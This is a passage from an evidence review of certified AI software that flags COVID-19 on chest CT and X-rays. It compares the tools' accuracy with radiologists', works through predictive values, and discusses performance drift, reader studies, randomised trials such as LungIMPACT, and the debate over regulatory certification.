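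From June 2020 to February 2021 the researchers approached nine companies. Five had no finished tool or could not agree terms for transferring the data. The other four, contextflow, icometrix, Infervision and Siemens, took part. Icometrix used version 0.6.0 of icolung, Infervision used the first version of InferRead CT Pneumonia, and Siemens used version 2.0 of its Pneumonia Assessment program. Each company downloaded the anonymised scans, ran its own software and returned a spreadsheet marking each scan as suspicious for COVID-19 or not. The companies did not know how many patients were infected. Two radiologists with seven and ten years' experience sorted the same scans under the same conditions.

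The results leave out the two infected patients whose lungs looked clear. The companies had not agreed to be named, so the tools are identified only by number.

| Reader | Infected, flagged (sensitivity) | Uninfected, not flagged (specificity) | PPV | NPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 46 of 48 (96%) | 278 of 449 (62%) | 21% | 99% | 0.79 |
| Tool 2 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 42 of 135 (31%) | 24% | 82% | 0.54 |
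| Tool 3 | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 360 of 450 (80%) | 25% | 95% | 0.71 |
| Tool 4 | 41 of 48 (85%) | 270 of 450 (60%) | 19% | 97% | 0.73 |
| Radiologist 1 | 44 of 48 (92%) | 394 of 450 (88%) | 44% | 99% | 0.90 |
| Radiologist 2 | 38 of 48 (79%) | 412 of 450 (92%) | 50% | 98% | 0.85 |

Tool 1 missed only two infected patients, fewer than either radiologist, but it raised 171 false alarms, compared with 56 and 38 for the radiologists. Its sensitivity was measured on 48 patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%. If the tool also missed the two patients with clear lungs, its sensitivity would be 92%.

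Tool 2 could read only scans taken without a contrast agent, a dye that makes blood vessels show up. That left 174 scans, of which 22% came from infected patients. Of the scans the tool flagged, 24% came from infected patients, so a flag gave a doctor almost no information about whether a patient was infected.

Because the companies returned a yes or no for each scan, each AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. Tool 1's 0.79 therefore can't be compared with the 0.78 for Ali-M3 in Japan, which researchers calculated from a graded score. Tools 1 and 3 may also differ partly because one company chose a more cautious threshold than the other.

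### Ground glass and agreement between the tools

Jungmann and colleagues also gave results for the 150 scans with ground glass, which included those of all 48 infected patients in the table above. Subtracting these results from the totals gives the results for the remaining scans. The table shows the share of uninfected patients each reader correctly left unflagged.

| Reader | Ground glass | No ground glass |
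|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 15 of 101 (15%) | 263 of 348 (76%) |
| Tool 2 | 19 of 49 (39%) | 23 of 86 (27%) |
| Tool 3 | 47 of 102 (46%) | 313 of 348 (90%) |
| Tool 4 | 54 of 102 (53%) | 216 of 348 (62%) |
| Radiologist 1 | 53 of 102 (52%) | 341 of 348 (98%) |
| Radiologist 2 | 68 of 102 (67%) | 344 of 348 (99%) |

Tool 1 flagged 132 of the 149 ground-glass scans it read, so it behaved much like a detector of ground glass from any cause. The radiologists also struggled with these scans, and the first wrongly flagged uninfected patients at least as often as tool 4 did. The biggest difference was in scans without ground glass, where the radiologists raised seven and four false alarms and tool 4 raised 132. A radiologist could probably dismiss most of tool 4's false alarms at a glance, but would have to open each scan to do so.

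The tools also disagreed about which patients to flag. The researchers measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 again means chance agreement. Tools 1 and 3 reached 0.37, and tools 1 and 4 reached 0.28. The other four pairs scored between −0.14 and 0.09, close to chance. (These figures almost certainly cover the full set of scans, although the article's caption ties them to the ground-glass scans. Tools 1 and 3 flagged such different numbers of ground-glass scans that a kappa of 0.37 would be impossible.) Two hospitals using different tools on the same patients would have isolated different people, so results for one tool don't show how well another with the same stated purpose will work.

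### How far the Mainz and Cologne results apply

Jungmann and colleagues describe all four tools as still under development and not yet for sale, which is surprising because icolung had a CE mark by May 2020 and Japan approved InferRead CT Pneumonia that June. The version numbers may explain part of this. Version 6 of icolung had no CE mark, and 0.6.0 may be that version. A company can fairly object that its current product is better than the one tested, but it should then have results for the current product.

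The comparison patients were certainly uninfected, but they weren't suspected of having COVID-19. Their doctors had ordered scans for various reasons, and 47% had no visible lung disease. The tools would probably have raised more false alarms on a ward of feverish patients. Also, 70% of the uninfected patients had received contrast, against 16% of the infected ones, so a program that had learned to associate contrast with being uninfected would have had an inflated score.

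All the scans came from Philips machines, so the results may not hold for hospitals that use another make. The companies ran the software themselves, so the hospitals could not check the settings or rule out that someone had looked at the scans before returning the results. There is no sign that anyone did, and the weak results make it unlikely. A hospital can remove this doubt by installing the software for a trial and running it itself.

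The most serious limitation for a buyer is that the article doesn't name the four companies. One company's tool had 96% sensitivity and another's was hardly better than chance, but a hospital can't tell from the article which is which.

### What a flag from the best tool means

Suppose a hospital buys tool 1, and the tool's sensitivity stays at 96% and its specificity at 62%. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients when 30%, 10% or 1% of them are infected. The last row gives the PPV of a reader with the same sensitivity (92%) and specificity (88%) as the first radiologist.

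| | 30% infected | 10% infected | 1% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, flagged | 2,880 | 960 | 96 |
| Infected, missed | 120 | 40 | 4 |
| Uninfected, flagged | 2,660 | 3,420 | 3,762 |
| Uninfected, not flagged | 4,340 | 5,580 | 6,138 |
| PPV of tool 1 | 2,880 of 5,540 = 52% | 960 of 4,380 = 22% | 96 of 3,858 = 2.5% |
| Infected among the unflagged | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| PPV of the radiologist | 77% | 46% | 7% |

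At 30% prevalence, about half of flagged patients are infected, and putting every flagged patient on a COVID-19 ward would expose 2,660 uninfected people to the virus. At 10%, about one flag in five is correct, which justifies a swab but not a diagnosis. At 1%, staff would follow up 39 false alarms for each infected patient and may well stop taking the flags seriously.

The result for unflagged patients looks much better, and there is a reasonable case for using the tool to save tests. At 1% prevalence, a hospital that swabbed only flagged patients would use 3,858 swabs instead of 10,000 and miss four infected people. But the 96% sensitivity applies to infected patients with visible signs in their lungs. The tool misses more infected people when many of them have clear lungs, as they do early in the illness or without symptoms.

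The 62% specificity also depends on the mix of patients. It is a weighted average of 15% for scans with ground glass and 76% for the rest. On a ward where half the uninfected patients had ground glass, specificity would be about 45%, and at 30% prevalence the PPV would fall from 52% to 43%. A hospital can calculate its own specificity if it knows the tool's specificity in each group and how common each group is among its uninfected patients.

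### Tests of other named tools

Most of the other tests outside Japan used chest X-rays. In *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested Lunit's INSIGHT CXR 2 on patients from four South Korean hospitals. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues (2023) tested CAD4COVID-XRay at four sites in Lesotho and South Africa. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, Baruah, Runge and colleagues (2022) tested BlueDocAI in South Carolina. They don't mention whether this commercial program is certified.

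The Geneva-based diagnostics organisation FIND tested two more tools in Malawi and Zambia (Linsen, Kamoun and colleagues, 2025, *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19*). Ebong, Büttner and colleagues tested a Siemens prototype for CT at the university hospital in Ulm (2023, *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis*).

| Tool | Image | Infected / uninfected | Result for the tool | Result for doctors |
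|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT CXR 2 | X-ray | 80 / 92 | AUC 0.71 | Chest radiologists 0.70, other doctors 0.58 |
| CAD4COVID-XRay | X-ray | 168 / 3,063 | AUC 0.60 | Sensitivity 30%, specificity 73% |
| BlueDocAI | X-ray | 60 / 60 | AUC 0.68 | AUC 0.67 |
| FIND's first tool | X-ray | 540 / 131 | AUC 0.57 | Sensitivity 73%, specificity 49% |
| FIND's second tool | X-ray | 540 / 131 | AUC 0.70 | As above |
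| Siemens prototype | CT | 52 / 92 | Sensitivity 81%, specificity 50% | Sensitivity 81%, specificity 96% |

On X-rays, the better tools did about as well as radiologists, but neither did well. Much of the problem must be the X-ray itself, which often doesn't show the disease. An X-ray tool can therefore be as good as a radiologist and still be wrong about a third of the time. On CT, where radiologists do better, the Siemens prototype did far worse than a radiologist with three years' experience, much as the four tools did in Mainz and Cologne.

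Some of the false alarms came from patients without pneumonia, who should have been easy to rule out. None of the uninfected patients in the South Korean test had signs of pneumonia on CT, yet Lunit's software flagged 48% of them. Lunit had not trained it on COVID-19 patients, and it responds to nodules and collapsed lungs as well as pneumonia, so some flags may have been correct findings of other conditions. The Siemens prototype flagged 27 of the 43 patients in Ulm who had no pneumonia. The researchers used the threshold that worked best on those same scans, which makes the prototype's results look better, and one author worked for Siemens. Staff also had to correct the prototype's outlines of the abnormal areas on every scan, and processing took nearly eight minutes on average. A hospital should time this step in its own test.

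After doctors who weren't radiologists saw the results from Lunit's software, their average AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.66, while that of the chest radiologists didn't change. A hospital without a radiologist at night might therefore reach a different decision about the tool than a large centre would.

The African tests show how much a tool's accuracy depends on the patients it is used on. In Lesotho and South Africa, most infected people had mild symptoms, and a radiologist found 100 of their 153 readable X-rays completely normal. Rapid antigen swabs detected 65% of infected people there with 98% specificity. The lead author had also led the 2020 study that introduced CAD4COVID-XRay, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make the tool look bad.

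In FIND's test, 53 of the 57 uninfected patients from Malawi came from a single hospital, while the other four Malawian hospitals supplied 201 infected patients and four uninfected ones. Any difference between the hospitals' machines or patients could therefore have raised or lowered the tools' scores. The second tool's AUC was 0.75 in Malawi and 0.66 in Zambia, and it's hard to say how much of that gap has to do with COVID-19. The study also excluded 40 of its 711 images, nearly 6%, because at least one of the tools could not process them, and the AUCs don't count these failures.

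FIND agreed not to name its two tools because many companies had by then withdrawn their COVID-19 products. Both makers had strict regulatory approval for at least one use of their chest X-ray software, though not necessarily for COVID-19.

Tools for other diseases differ just as widely. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a May 2026 British comparison of seven products on the X-rays of 5,235 patients, 1.4% of whom had a visible, confirmed cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 21% to 78% and specificity from 59% to 98%, and agreement between the products was low (Fleiss's kappa 0.24). All seven have a CE mark, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026). They include Qure.ai's qXR and an X-ray product from Infervision. Some researchers still don't name the products they test. For example,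 *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, published in September 2026, compares "vendor A" with "vendor B". Buyers who can't find published results for a named product have to test it themselves.

### Why a good result goes out of date

CAD4COVID-XRay had an AUC of 0.81 in its first published test, according to the review *A Promising and Challenging Approach*. The patients in that test came from a Dutch hospital early in the pandemic, when many arrived seriously ill and almost nobody had immunity. The AUC was 0.60 for the southern African patients, who came between December 2020 and August 2022. Murphy and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to milder illness, which they link to changing variants and growing immunity. The two populations also differed in other ways, and the researchers had no record of who had been vaccinated.

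Linsen and colleagues compared patients from before and after November 2021, when the Omicron variant was taking over in the region. The second tool's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.65, but the first tool's rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Each tool's confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so we can't tell from these data whether Omicron made either tool better or worse. A single hospital would have fewer patients and would probably need several months of data to detect a change of this size.

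Each kind of change calls for a different check.

| What changes | What it can affect | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients infected | PPV and NPV | Prevalence, from recent PCR results; no new scans needed |
| Vaccination, past infection or a new variant | Sensitivity | Share of recent infected patients flagged, and how many have clear lungs |
| Influenza season or a different mix of patients | Specificity | Share of recent uninfected patients flagged, by diagnosis |
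| New scanner or scan settings | Both | The same figures for scans from the new set-up |
| New software version or threshold | Both | The old and new versions on the same stored scans |

The share of scans the tool flags is the simplest number to watch, but it is a poor guide to how common infection is. In the worked example, tool 1 flags 44% of patients when 10% are infected and 39% when 1% are. A sudden jump from 44% to 60% in an ordinary month is more informative, because it suggests that the software, the scanner or the patients have changed.

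A hospital that checks only the flagged patients can measure the tool's PPV but not how many infections it misses. The hospital should also swab a random sample of unflagged patients. If none of 300 is infected, the infection rate among unflagged patients is probably below 1%.

When sensitivity falls, a radiologist can help find the reason by reading the same recent scans blind. In Lesotho and South Africa, the radiologist did as badly as the software, so Murphy and colleagues concluded that most of the images did not show the disease and that the program did not need retraining. If the radiologist finds pneumonias that the software misses, the fault is more likely to be in the software or how it handles the hospital's images.

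When a new version comes out, the hospital should compare its answers with the old version's on each stored scan. Suppose the update changes the answer on 20 of 300 scans, correcting 15 errors and introducing five new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the update is probably an improvement. The hospital should still review the five new errors, especially if they're all missed infections. It should never give the vendor the stored scans, because a program retrained on them would pass the next comparison without being any better. Vendors that update their software through the cloud, as icolung's developers did, need to announce each new version in time for the hospital to run this check.

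A hospital may be able to change the threshold when conditions change. The NHS team published a tool that helps developers choose a threshold based on how common COVID-19 is in the community. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a framework from July 2026, recommends adjusting thresholds where needed and monitoring the software for as long as it's in use, but limits local recalibration to what the product supports and the law permits. Before changing a threshold, a hospital should ask the vendor whether the certificate still covers the tool at the new setting, then test that setting on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

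## Testing whether a certified tool helps patients

A tool can pass every check on local scans and still make no difference to patients. It helps only if it leads someone to make a better decision early enough to matter. Nearly all the evidence behind the certified COVID-19 products came from accuracy studies, which don't measure whether this happens.

### From a flag to a better outcome

If software flags a feverish patient's CT five minutes after the scan and the PCR result arrives the next day, the flag could determine which ward the patient sleeps on. Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, link the uncertainty during such a wait to delayed treatment and infections caught in hospital. A faster test shortens the wait and makes the scan less useful. According to NIHR, the UK's health research funder,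 one AI test that needs no scan rules out infection within an hour of arrival.

The flag may also fail to improve care while doctors wait for the PCR result. A ward may isolate every feverish patient until the result arrives, whether or not the software flags them. Doctors who have seen dozens of false alarms may stop looking at flags. A doctor who trusts the software too much may send an unflagged but infected patient to an open ward, in which case the tool has made care worse.

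| Step | What has to happen | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The result arrives while the diagnosis is still open | Minutes from scan to result, compared with the wait for PCR |
| Reading | The doctor reads the scan better or faster | Sensitivity, specificity and reading time, with and without the software |
| Decision | Staff isolate, test or treat some patients differently | Time to isolation; infected patients sent to ordinary wards (missed cases); uninfected patients isolated unnecessarily |
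| Care | Those decisions improve care | Infections caught in hospital, length of stay, intensive care admissions |
| Outcome | Fewer patients die or stay ill | Deaths, lasting illness |

A study should measure more than one step. If it measures only deaths and finds no difference, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong, late or ignored.

Triage software can lose much of its value by flagging too many scans. Suppose 40 scans are waiting, four of them from infected patients, and a radiologist needs five minutes for each. In random order, the average report is ready after about 100 minutes. If the software flags only the four infected patients, their reports are ready after about 12 minutes on average. The most sensitive tool in the Mainz and Cologne test would flag about 18 of the 40, so the infected patients it flagged would wait about 48 minutes on average. The unflagged patients,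 including any infected ones the software missed, would wait an average of nearly two and a half hours.

### Reader studies with and without the software

In a reader study, doctors interpret the same images with and without the software, and their answers don't affect any patient's care. In a 2021 test of Lunit's X-ray software by Hwang and colleagues, five chest radiologists and five other doctors rated 172 X-rays, then saw the software's results and could change their ratings. The false-alarm rates below are the share of the 92 uninfected patients whom each doctor suspected of having pneumonia.

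| Reader | Infected patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 71% | 48% |
| Chest radiologists alone | 65% | 36% |
| Chest radiologists with the software | 63% | 31% |
| Other doctors alone | 54% | 41% |
| Other doctors with the software | 62% | 35% |

The average doctor who was not a radiologist found about six more of the 80 infected patients and raised about six fewer false alarms. The changes among the radiologists were small enough to be due to chance.

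The doctors raised fewer false alarms when they used the software, even though the software itself raised more than they did. This could happen because the software and the doctors made mistakes on different patients, and the absence of a flag could persuade a doctor to drop a wrong suspicion. One patient had fever and breathlessness but no pneumonia on CT. Eight of the ten doctors suspected pneumonia from the X-ray alone, but only three did after seeing that the software had not flagged it. The symptoms came from a blood clot in a lung artery, which the doctors still had to find.

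These gains may not carry over to a ward, because the study included no patients who had pneumonia without COVID-19, and the doctors never had to judge a flag from the tool on such a patient.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* describes how Bai and colleagues tested that harder task on CT. Six radiologists with at least ten years' experience sorted scans into COVID-19 and other pneumonia, and their accuracy rose from 85% to 90% when they could see the software's prediction. The software alone scored 96%, so the radiologists must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. But this was a research model, and the certified tools did much worse on scans that showed ground glass.

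Software can also save reading time. In *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia*, researchers at Renmin Hospital in Wuhan reported that their model cut radiologists' CT reading time by 65%, but they compared the readers and the model on only 27 patients. A larger study at Yonsei University in Seoul timed 11 radiologists reading 18,680 chest X-rays in late 2021, with commercial software available for two months and unavailable for two. The software can shorten reading times, according to HospiMedica's *Artificial Intelligence Shortens Reading Times of Radiologists for Chest X-Rays*. Faster reading helps patients only if scans are waiting for a radiologist.

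### What happened when hospitals switched the software on

Singapore's national COVID-19 screening centre used a model built by local researchers to put flagged X-rays at the top of the radiologists' list. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, compared the three weeks before the launch with the three weeks after. The average time to a finished report fell from nine minutes to seven. The centre was already well within its agreed target of one hour, so the two-minute reduction probably changed little. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the software's effect from other changes, such as fewer patients or more practised staff.

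The model did its stated job well, detecting 79% of the pneumonias that senior radiologists saw, with 97% specificity. But it flagged only 48 (8%) of the 607 patients who had a positive PCR test. Most patients in the study were young men, many with mild symptoms or none. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 250 of 3,714 X-rays. Roughly 19% of the flagged patients were therefore infected, compared with 16% of all patients, which made a flag nearly useless for deciding whom to isolate.

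Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, asked doctors whether an AI program had affected their decisions. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health switched on the locally built program on 25 March 2020. It coloured the parts of each X-ray likely to show pneumonia and was labelled investigational. Over the next weeks, research assistants collected doctors' answers about 202 X-rays.

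In 41 cases (20%), the doctor reported that the software contributed to a decision. It affected the treatment plan in 12 cases, the choice of tests in 11, the time spent in the department in 11, and the choice between admission and discharge in four. Several doctors ordered a PCR test because of the software, and some of their patients tested positive and went into quarantine. These are the clearest reports of COVID-19 imaging software changing patients' care. However, the study had no comparison group and did not check whether the changed decisions were better. Doctors could also decline the survey, so the answers may come mostly from those who liked or disliked the tool.

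### A benefit built into a calculation

*AI-Based Chest CT Analysis for Rapid COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Esposito, Ernst and colleagues, 2022) used a model to estimate icolung's benefit. Some of the researchers worked for icometrix, the company behind icolung. The model compared two scenarios for Belgian hospital patients having a chest CT. In one, nobody tested them for COVID-19, and infected patients went home undetected. In the other, icolung analysed every scan and staff used PCR to check the patients it flagged. The estimates below are for 1,000 patients, 4% of them infected.

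| | Without icolung | With icolung |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €301,910 | €453,129 |
| Further infections | 49.8 | 31.4 |
| Days in hospital | 1.02 | 0.95 |

The researchers judged icolung cost-effective at preventing infections, at about €8,200 each. They assumed, without measuring it, that icolung would cut the risk of a long hospital stay or intensive care by 10%, a figure based on expert opinion according to their table of inputs. Even with that assumption, avoiding one day in hospital cost about €2 million. In their most favourable case, with 46% of patients infected, it cost about €9,200, still far more than the €1,000 they assigned to an ordinary hospital day.

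The comparison with no testing also makes the software look better than a comparison with universal PCR testing would. At the model's price of €100 per PCR test, swabbing all 1,000 patients would have cost €100,000, about a third less than the €151,000 that the icolung scenario added. In the model, PCR and icolung have almost the same sensitivity (96%), so universal swabbing would have found about as many infections. Hospitals did not have enough swabs for this in April 2020, but many did by July 2022, when the article appeared.

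### Randomised trials

One certified COVID-19 tool, the Romanian program Rayscape, was tested in a randomised trial. Rayscape has a CE mark and measures the share of the lung affected on CT. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* (Bercean, Birhala and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which took place at a hospital in Timișoara that already used the software. For each new scan from a patient with confirmed infection, the company's server randomly sent the radiologist either the software's analysis or a notice that it was unavailable. Two other radiologists outlined the affected areas by hand to provide the reference standard.

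Radiologists overestimated the affected share by an average of 9.5 percentage points without the software and 1.0 with it. The error without the software is large enough to matter, because neighbouring grades of severity differ by an average of 15 to 25 points, according to the article. But a radiologist could do well in this trial by copying the software's figure, and the researchers did not measure whether the more accurate estimates changed anyone's treatment.

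The trial was also small, with 76 patients in the analysis, and the company's staff took part in it. The article gives two dates for its public registration, 1 February and 16 March 2022. If the second is right, the researchers registered the trial the day after enrolment ended, too late to show that they had chosen the main measure in advance.

No randomised trial of a certified COVID-19 imaging tool appears to have measured isolation, length of stay or deaths. The closest evidence comes from trials of general chest X-ray products that companies also promoted for COVID-19.

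Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023), in *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, randomised 3,576 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. Trainee radiologists on duty read half the patients' X-rays with Lunit's INSIGHT CXR and the other half without it. At least 30 days later, the researchers used medical records to determine which patients had had an acute chest disease.

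| | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Acute disease found (sensitivity) | 317 of 472 (67.2%) | 324 of 491 (66.0%) |
| False alarms | 249 of 1,289 (19.3%) | 245 of 1,324 (18.5%) |

The software made no detectable difference, though the trial can't exclude a moderate effect, since the confidence interval for sensitivity with the software runs from about 58% to 74%. The 2021 reader study found an improvement among non-radiologists, but it did not appear among these trainees, who were working at normal speed on real patients. They missed about a third of the acute disease with or without the software, perhaps because much of it was invisible on the X-ray.

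The software can help with a different task, finding lung nodules. HealthDay describes a trial in Seoul, with 5,238 people in each group, in which experienced radiologists found nodules that needed follow-up in 0.59% of people (about 31) with commercial AI and 0.25% (about 13) without it. A second reader is most useful for findings like these, which are small, rare and easy to overlook. A doctor examining a breathless patient in an emergency department is already looking for pneumonia, so a second reader would probably help less.

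### LungIMPACT and the value of a faster report

The largest trial, LungIMPACT, tested triage. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. Qure.ai's qXR processed all of them. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so they could report those first. On the other days, staff saw the software's marks only when they opened the X-ray.

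| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients got their CT scans no earlier, and the two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. Cancer stage and time to treatment didn't differ significantly either.

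Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, told UCLH, the London hospital trust that led it, that the bottleneck was "everything that happens next", such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. English guidance asks for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Hospitals did 477 of the trial's 13,347 CT scans within that time, and prioritisation barely changed the number. An earlier study by members of the same team sped up the CT as well as the report. Radiographers reported X-rays on the spot and sent patients straight to a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

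LungIMPACT studied lung cancer, whereas staff on a COVID-19 ward make decisions within hours. The same problem would arise there if a tool flagged a patient an hour earlier but no isolation room was free. The trial also compared two ways of using qXR, so it does not show whether reading with qXR is better than reading without it.

### Whether doctors filtered out the false alarms

Japan's health ministry approved tools with low specificity partly because it expected doctors to discard the false alarms. Studies of doctors using such software partly support this expectation. In the Lunit reader study, doctors raised fewer false alarms with the software than without it. In the Seoul emergency department, the false alarm rate hardly changed, but that result is ambiguous because it would have been the same if doctors had ignored the software.

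Doctors can filter the software's flags well only if they have an independent way to tell which are correct. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated simple rules for combining an emergency doctor's reading of an X-ray with the software's. Accepting a finding if either reports it catches more disease but adds false alarms, while requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Catching more disease with fewer false alarms takes judgement about each patient. The non-radiologists in the Lunit study did this with patients whose lungs were either infected or free of pneumonia. Nobody has shown that doctors can do it when the software flags most scans with ground glass, as the most sensitive tool in Mainz and Cologne did.

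Doctors who discard false alarms will also discard some correct flags. In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 (81%). (The article's abstract reports actionable findings in 6,750, but that figure includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) The people writing the reports said they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly. But in 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal and the report called it normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal.

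Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors among those 53 cases, because some of the flags may have marked something unrelated to the cancer. Still, a regulator that relies on doctors to filter flags should ask how many correct ones they dismiss. None of the Japanese approval tests measured this, because they tested the software without a doctor.

### The dispute over certification

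Critics argue that certification let unproven tools into hospitals. Researchers cited by Antonissen and colleagues have argued that regulatory approval does not guarantee clinical effectiveness, especially when companies test their products mainly on stored scans. Buyers can easily take a certificate as evidence that a tool works, and some vendors encouraged them to. Staff also spend time installing an unproven tool and dealing with its false alarms, which can put uninfected patients at risk if the hospital isolates them with infected ones.

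Later official judgements mostly support the critics. Woznitza and colleagues report that NICE reviewed AI for chest X-rays and found too little evidence to recommend any product. NICE asked hospitals to evaluate products carefully and named LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions. AuntMinnie's *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* reports that researchers who tried COVID-19 software on X-rays in practice, two years into the pandemic, concluded that it might at best help emergency staff decide whom to test and isolate.

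Defenders can reply that certification was never meant to prove that a tool improved patients' outcomes. European law accepts accurate diagnostic information as a clinical benefit, and a US emergency authorisation requires only that a product may be effective. Radiologists routinely use scanners and measuring tools that nobody has tested for their effect on deaths. The COVID-19 products were aids, and a doctor remained responsible for each decision. In March 2020 a hospital without PCR results still had to decide where to place patients, and a tool with 60% specificity may have been better than a guess. If the tool helped, patients could have died because hospitals waited a year for a trial.

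The defenders are right about the law. Their claim that the tools were only aids is less convincing, because an aid can still mislead, and one made no detectable difference in the Seoul emergency department. Their best argument is the emergency, which can justify selling an unproven tool in April 2020 but doesn't explain why so little evidence on patients had appeared by 2022, after hospitals had run some of these products on tens of thousands of scans. Neither side can show how many patients the tools helped or harmed, because hardly anyone measured this.

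Much of the disagreement is about who should have tested whether the tools helped patients. If regulators had demanded proof of benefit before sale, they would have blocked every COVID-19 imaging tool in the spring of 2020, including any that worked. But leaving the question to hospitals would have required each one to run its own study during the pandemic. Japan compromised by approving products on condition that companies later study their usefulness, but it didn't specify an outcome to measure. Approval that expired unless the company reported a specific outcome, such as time to isolation, would have been stricter without delaying the first sale.

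### What a fast trial would have taken

Hospitals could have used the software while a trial was running. A hospital that is introducing the software anyway can switch it on for a random half of its patients and compare the two groups. Rayscape's trial enrolled 85 patients in just over three weeks, and the server randomised them without extra work for the radiologists. The San Diego departments got their software running in 12 days, so they could perhaps have started a trial almost as quickly.

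The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on which step it measures. These hypothetical trials have a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patients isolated unnecessarily | 40% | 30% | About 350 uninfected |
| Infected patients sent to an ordinary ward | 10% | 5% | About 430 infected |
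| Deaths among infected patients | 10% | 9% | About 13,500 infected |

The San Diego departments took 1,960 chest X-rays in the month of the survey. If half were from patients with suspected COVID-19 and one in ten of those was infected, the departments could have finished the first trial in a month. The second would have needed about 8,600 suspected patients, which nine health systems of that size could have enrolled in a month. Only a very large national trial could have detected the difference in deaths, so a trial during a single wave could realistically have measured only decisions about isolation.

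Randomising by patient can blur the result, because doctors may learn from the software and apply what they learn to the other patients. LungIMPACT randomised by day, partly to even out differences in staffing. Patients who arrive on the same day share the same staff and bed shortages, so this design needs more patients than the table shows. Randomising by day can also save a hospital much of the paperwork. An ethics committee let LungIMPACT proceed without individual consent because every patient received normal care. Notices in the departments explained how to opt out, and one person did.

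A tool is harder to test after a full launch. In the October 2026 study that simulated combined readings, doctors could already see the software's results in routine use, so its flags may have influenced which patients got a CT and thus who entered the study.

Two later trial protocols use designs that would have suited a pandemic. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System*, a 2025 protocol from researchers at National Taiwan University Hospital, randomly assigns whole wards to receive the software's results or to continue as usual. The software looks for misplaced breathing and feeding tubes and for collapsed lungs, and the researchers will compare deaths, complications, length of stay and cost. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a 2026 protocol, uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually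 gets the software, in random order. Hospitals that can't all install a product at the same time could use this design, with the sites still waiting as the comparison. The 2026 trial mainly measures how accurately general practitioners read X-rays with the software, so a good result would not show whether their patients do better.
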